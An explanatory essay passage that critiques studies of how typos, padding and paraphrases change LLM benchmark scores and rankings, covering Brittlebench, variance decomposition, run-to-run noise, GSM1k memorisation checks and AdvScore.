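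Romanou and colleagues applied the edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA) and to GSM8K and HumanEval, which tests code writing. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows results on the multiple-choice benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt. The average drop weights all 15 edits equally.

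| Model | Unedited accuracy | Average drop | Largest drop | Most harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 1.5 | 6.5 | Extra spaces |
| Qwen 32B | 81.5% | 2.0 | 7.5 | Typos |
| Qwen 4B | 75.7% | 2.3 | 9.3 | Typos |
| Qwen 8B | 78.5% | 2.4 | 16.5 | Quotation marks |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 2.6 | 7.5 | Typos |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 3.1 | 10.5 | Quotation marks |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 4.1 | 9.3 | Typos |
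| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 4.7 | 21.6 | Quotation marks |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, matches the last row. That figure is in percentage points, and the drop is half of the model's original accuracy. Some other drops were larger, such as the 27.3 points Qwen 8B lost to quotation marks when the prompt included worked examples.

To test whether the edits preserved the labels, GPT-5 checked 2,400 items with the four riskiest edits (typos and deleted, merged or split words). It judged that all but five (99.8%) kept the crucial information. Three experts also labelled 35 items for each combination of benchmark and edit.

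The experts seem to have been stricter than GPT-5, which rejected almost nothing. GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time, so they must have rejected about 6% of the items, unless the sample contained deliberately faulty items, as the researchers' separate check of paraphrases did. If 6% of the items were invalid, a model with 80% accuracy could lose three or four points because of them, a large part of the drop from typos.

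Format also affects the results. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%, far below chance. The marking program reads only answers inside a particular tag, and the model probably often left the tag out. On HumanEval, models copied split words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and Qwen 32B's score fell from 37.2% to about 1% under the word edits. These are real failures, but they don't show that the models misunderstood the questions.

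Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much of this sensitivity comes from the marking. They gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy was 28 points when a program compared the probabilities of the options, but only half a point when another language model marked the written answers. The same change in marking raised the average rank correlation between instructions, for four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models stay in the same order. Individual answers can still change when the score is stable. People checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the questions and found that it got 14% of them right with some instructions and wrong with others.

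### The largest of many drops

Brittlebench gives the largest drop within each group of edits as its main results. Picking the largest of several measured drops exaggerates the harm, even when the edits do nothing. Suppose no edit has any effect and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. On average, the lowest of three scores will be below the model's true accuracy by 1.3 points, the lowest of six by 1.9, and the lowest of 15 by 2.6. The word-level group has six edits and the others have three each, so the word-level group would look more harmful by chance alone.

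Chance can't explain a 21.6-point drop, but a single bad edit can still make a model's results misleading. Qwen 8B has the fourth-smallest average drop of the eight models but the second-largest worst-case drop. Few people type five quotation marks at each end of a question, and without that edit, Qwen 8B's average drop would be 1.4 points.

The worst case is the right measure when someone can choose the edit, such as an attacker looking for a prompt that breaks a safeguard. For ordinary use, an average that weights each edit by how often people make that mistake would be more informative. Researchers who want the worst case can find the most harmful edit on half of the items and measure its effect on the other half, which removes the exaggeration due to chance.

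### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, the share of the variation in a model's results that comes from changes within items. The table shows a made-up model's answers to four items, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong.

| Item | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
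| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance within items

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The item averages have a variance of 0.125 because some items are harder than others. The variance is 0.25 within items 2 and 3 and zero within items 1 and 4, so the average within-item variance is also 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125/0.25 = 50%.

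Every column has two right answers, so none of the edits lowers the score. The brittleness score measures instability that the accuracy figures don't show, but it can also rise when a model improves. If this model learned to solve item 4 in every version, the total variance would fall to 0.1875 and the brittleness score would rise to 67%, although none of its answers had become less stable.

Romanou and colleagues report a score of around half for most of the open models and more than roughly a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The score is over half for MMLU and GPQA. The researchers suggest that many models now know the material in these benchmarks about equally well, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. They point out that harsher edits would raise every score, so the figures are comparable only between models tested with the same edits.

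A bigger problem is that they ran each version only once. If the made-up model got each of items 2 and 3 right half the time, four runs of the original questions could produce the same table. Romanou and colleagues' full formula has a third term for this run-to-run variation, but they assume it is close to zero. They acknowledge that this makes their score an upper bound on the effect of the edits.

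*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a decomposition with separate terms for items, wordings and repetitions. Estimating the repetition term requires repeated runs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repetition alone accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance. The share may be smaller on multiple-choice questions, where answers vary less than in creative writing.

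### Would a plain re-run change the ranking?

Brittlebench's other headline result is that a single edit changes the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models, and it counts a ranking as changed even if just two adjacent models swap places. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks disturbed the order most, with average rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67. Spaces around punctuation disturbed it less, with a correlation of 0.91, close to the 0.94 that results from swapping one adjacent pair among six models.

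Romanou and colleagues did not report how often the ranking would change if they ran the unedited questions twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, provides a way to estimate it. Some of the noise in a comparison comes from which questions are in the test, and some from models giving different answers to the same question. For many benchmarks, Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models is about

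√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is a model's accuracy and N is the number of questions. Varying answers usually contribute more than half of the variance.

Suppose six models have true scores spaced two points apart, centred on 60%, on a test with 448 questions, the size of GPQA. The formula gives each score a standard error of 2.3 points. If half of the variance comes from models answering differently from run to run, that source alone gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Two neighbouring models would then change places between one run and the next about 20% of the time. If the five neighbouring pairs were independent, at least one pair would swap in about two-thirds of re-runs.

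That is close to 63%, but the true rate for Brittlebench is probably lower, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance has much less effect on it, and some of the six models have scores that are far apart. Models also vary less when they always choose their most probable next word. Even then, a meaningless edit can act like a re-run by making some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. A fair test would compare the edits with several re-runs and count only the changes in rank beyond those that the re-runs produce.

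In other kinds of test, scores can change a lot when the same test is simply run again. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the language model that marked the answers also varied. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that one model's chess-style rating varied by 349 points over three runs of the same programming contests, while another's varied by only 29. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each system 30 times and found that scores overlapped enough for a single run of each to reverse a ranking.

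Running a test more often doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Zhou, Wen and Choi (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. For 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, they could not tell which model would do better on new problems.

Comparing models question by question makes smaller differences detectable, because the same questions are hard for similar models. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if researchers compare only overall scores. Wang estimates that comparing results question by question and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between two and four points.

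Lunardi and colleagues found much steadier rankings than Romanou and colleagues did. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was above 0.9 between model rankings on the original and paraphrased questions for every benchmark. Their models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so most pairs were too far apart to swap places. They also used only paraphrases, which moved scores less than padding did in Brittlebench.

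### Paraphrases that suit the models

GPT-4o's paraphrases did little to lower scores in Brittlebench. None of the three versions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by more than 0.4 points, and all three raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by about two to three points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to rewording. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by replacing unusual phrasing with standard English, or the models may do better on text that a model wrote.

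In either of the last two cases, the paraphrases would underestimate how much people's own rewording affects a model. The quality checks can't show whether this happened. Experts gave 98% of the paraphrases one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, but a paraphrase that makes the question clearer could also earn a high rating.

GPT-5 is an exception. It lost 4.6 to 5.7 points on the paraphrases, which is hard to explain if models do best on text from their own developer's models. But the paraphrases may not be the cause, because GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points on ten of the 15 edits. These included spaces around punctuation, on which no other model lost more than about one point. Losses this similar could mean that the unedited run scored unusually high or used different settings. Repeating that run would show whether it did.

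GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Its score on the unedited test was below that of Qwen 8B, a much smaller model, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs with more reasoning.

Lunardi and colleagues' study has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases and was also one of the 34 models tested. The number of different answers rose as the researchers added paraphrases, and they treat this as a sign that the paraphrases kept the meaning. But that number can never fall as paraphrases are added, and it would also rise if some of them changed the meaning. A better design would have people and several models reword the same questions, then compare how far scores fall on each set.

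### Separating memorisation from difficulty

A derived set stays close to its seed benchmark, so a model may score lower on it because the model memorised seed items or because the new items are harder. Researchers can separate these causes by writing new questions as difficult as those in the seed benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model.

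1. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps.
2. Other people solved it without seeing the answer. The researchers discarded it if the answers differed, which left 1,419 of the 2,108 problems.
3. After a final audit, they removed more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

They then tested whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, were trained only on text that predates GSM8K, and they did about equally well on both sets. This check is weak because these models solve so few problems that a modest difference in difficulty would barely affect their scores.

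The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about eight points, and most of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which is evidence that memorisation was part of the cause. Models that had memorised some questions could still reason, though. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved over half of the new problems.

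The results may slightly underestimate memorisation. The second step removed many problems with doubtful answers, but GSM8K still contained the faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues later found. A model that had memorised nothing would therefore probably score a little higher on GSM1k, and some of the Claude models did.

Older models are useful when nobody can write matched questions. If a model that predates the seed benchmark also does worse on the derived set, memorisation can't explain its drop. Subtracting that drop from a newer model's should leave the part due to memorisation, but the result depends on whether drops are measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. Suppose the newer model falls from 90% to 80% and the older one from 50% to 44%. The newer model loses four more points, which suggests memorisation, but it loses 11% of its score while the older model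 loses 12%, which suggests none. The comparison works best when the two models have similar scores on the seed benchmark, and few models that predate an old benchmark score as high as today's.

### Comparing models with people

A drop also says nothing about whether people find the same items hard. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose AdvScore, which counts a question as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely to answer it correctly than skilled models. It uses item response theory, the method that Land used to find faulty answer keys. The chance that subject i answers question j correctly is

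p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ)))

where β is the subject's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled subjects from unskilled ones. The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here μ is a typical skilled person's probability of answering correctly minus a typical skilled model's, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. κ rewards questions that separate subjects well, and δ is meant to penalise questions on which experts disagree. If the person has an 80% chance and the model 50%, with κ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the score is 0.3 × 1.9/1.1 = 0.52. A negative score means that models do better than people.

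Sung and colleagues compared four sets that people had written to be hard for AI systems. They built one of these, AdvQA, themselves.

| Set | AdvScore | μ | κ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The penalty for disagreement doesn't work as intended, because it measures the spread of the experts' predicted chances of answering correctly rather than the spread of their actual answers. The researchers give the example of an ambiguous question, "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Skill hardly helps with this question, so γ is close to zero, every expert has about a 50% chance, and the penalty almost vanishes. The penalty is larger for questions that separate experts of different skill, and in the table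 δ is highest for the two sets with the highest κ. The ambiguous question still gets a low score, because people and models have nearly the same chance of answering it correctly and μ is close to zero.

The score also depends on who answers the questions. Both crowdworkers and teams of trivia experts answered AdvQA's questions, but only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle's. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person wrote "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. Part of the difference between the two sets' scores may therefore come from who answered the questions.

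AdvScore can track how a set ages, because researchers can keep the human answers and recalculate the score with newer models. Sung and colleagues did this with models from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe was the most adversarial set in 2020 but declined sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so they are now easier for models than for people. AdvQA declined least, but it was new, and its writers used feedback from models that were already fairly weak in 2023. Its positive score comes from models that are now at least two years old.

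### Newer models

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on multi-turn science tasks edited to mislead them, for example by confusing correlation with causation. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell sharply in some of these tests and only slightly in others. The edits test whether a model resists bad reasoning, so these drops aren't comparable with those caused by typos or paraphrases.

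Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4 with lighter typos than Brittlebench's, changing one character in 10% of the words. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when they replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, and to 85.8% when they swapped adjacent letters in a word. With high reasoning effort, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. Filler words such as "um" had little effect on the open models in the study.

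The researchers conclude that GPT-5.4 with reasoning lost the most from keyboard errors of any configuration they tested, at 14.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.6 points but started from 69.6%, so it lost 21% of its original score, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. Their finding that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile is also uncertain, because they tested this model on only about 100 questions per benchmark.

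Some of the typos may have changed the correct answers. Swapping two digits turns 48 into 84, and Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers caused most of the failures on GSM8K. Their printed examples change only letters, but if the program also edits digits, a model could not recover the original question by reasoning. Brittlebench's typos do not change mathematical expressions.

Romanou and colleagues found that edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy slightly less when it wrote out its reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64% (2.38 points) with written reasoning and from 92.00% to 89.21% (2.79 points) without it. The researchers describe this as a 17% smaller drop, and the difference is statistically significant. But the odds ratios are 0.73 with reasoning and 0.72 without, so by that measure reasoning made almost no difference to the model's robustness.
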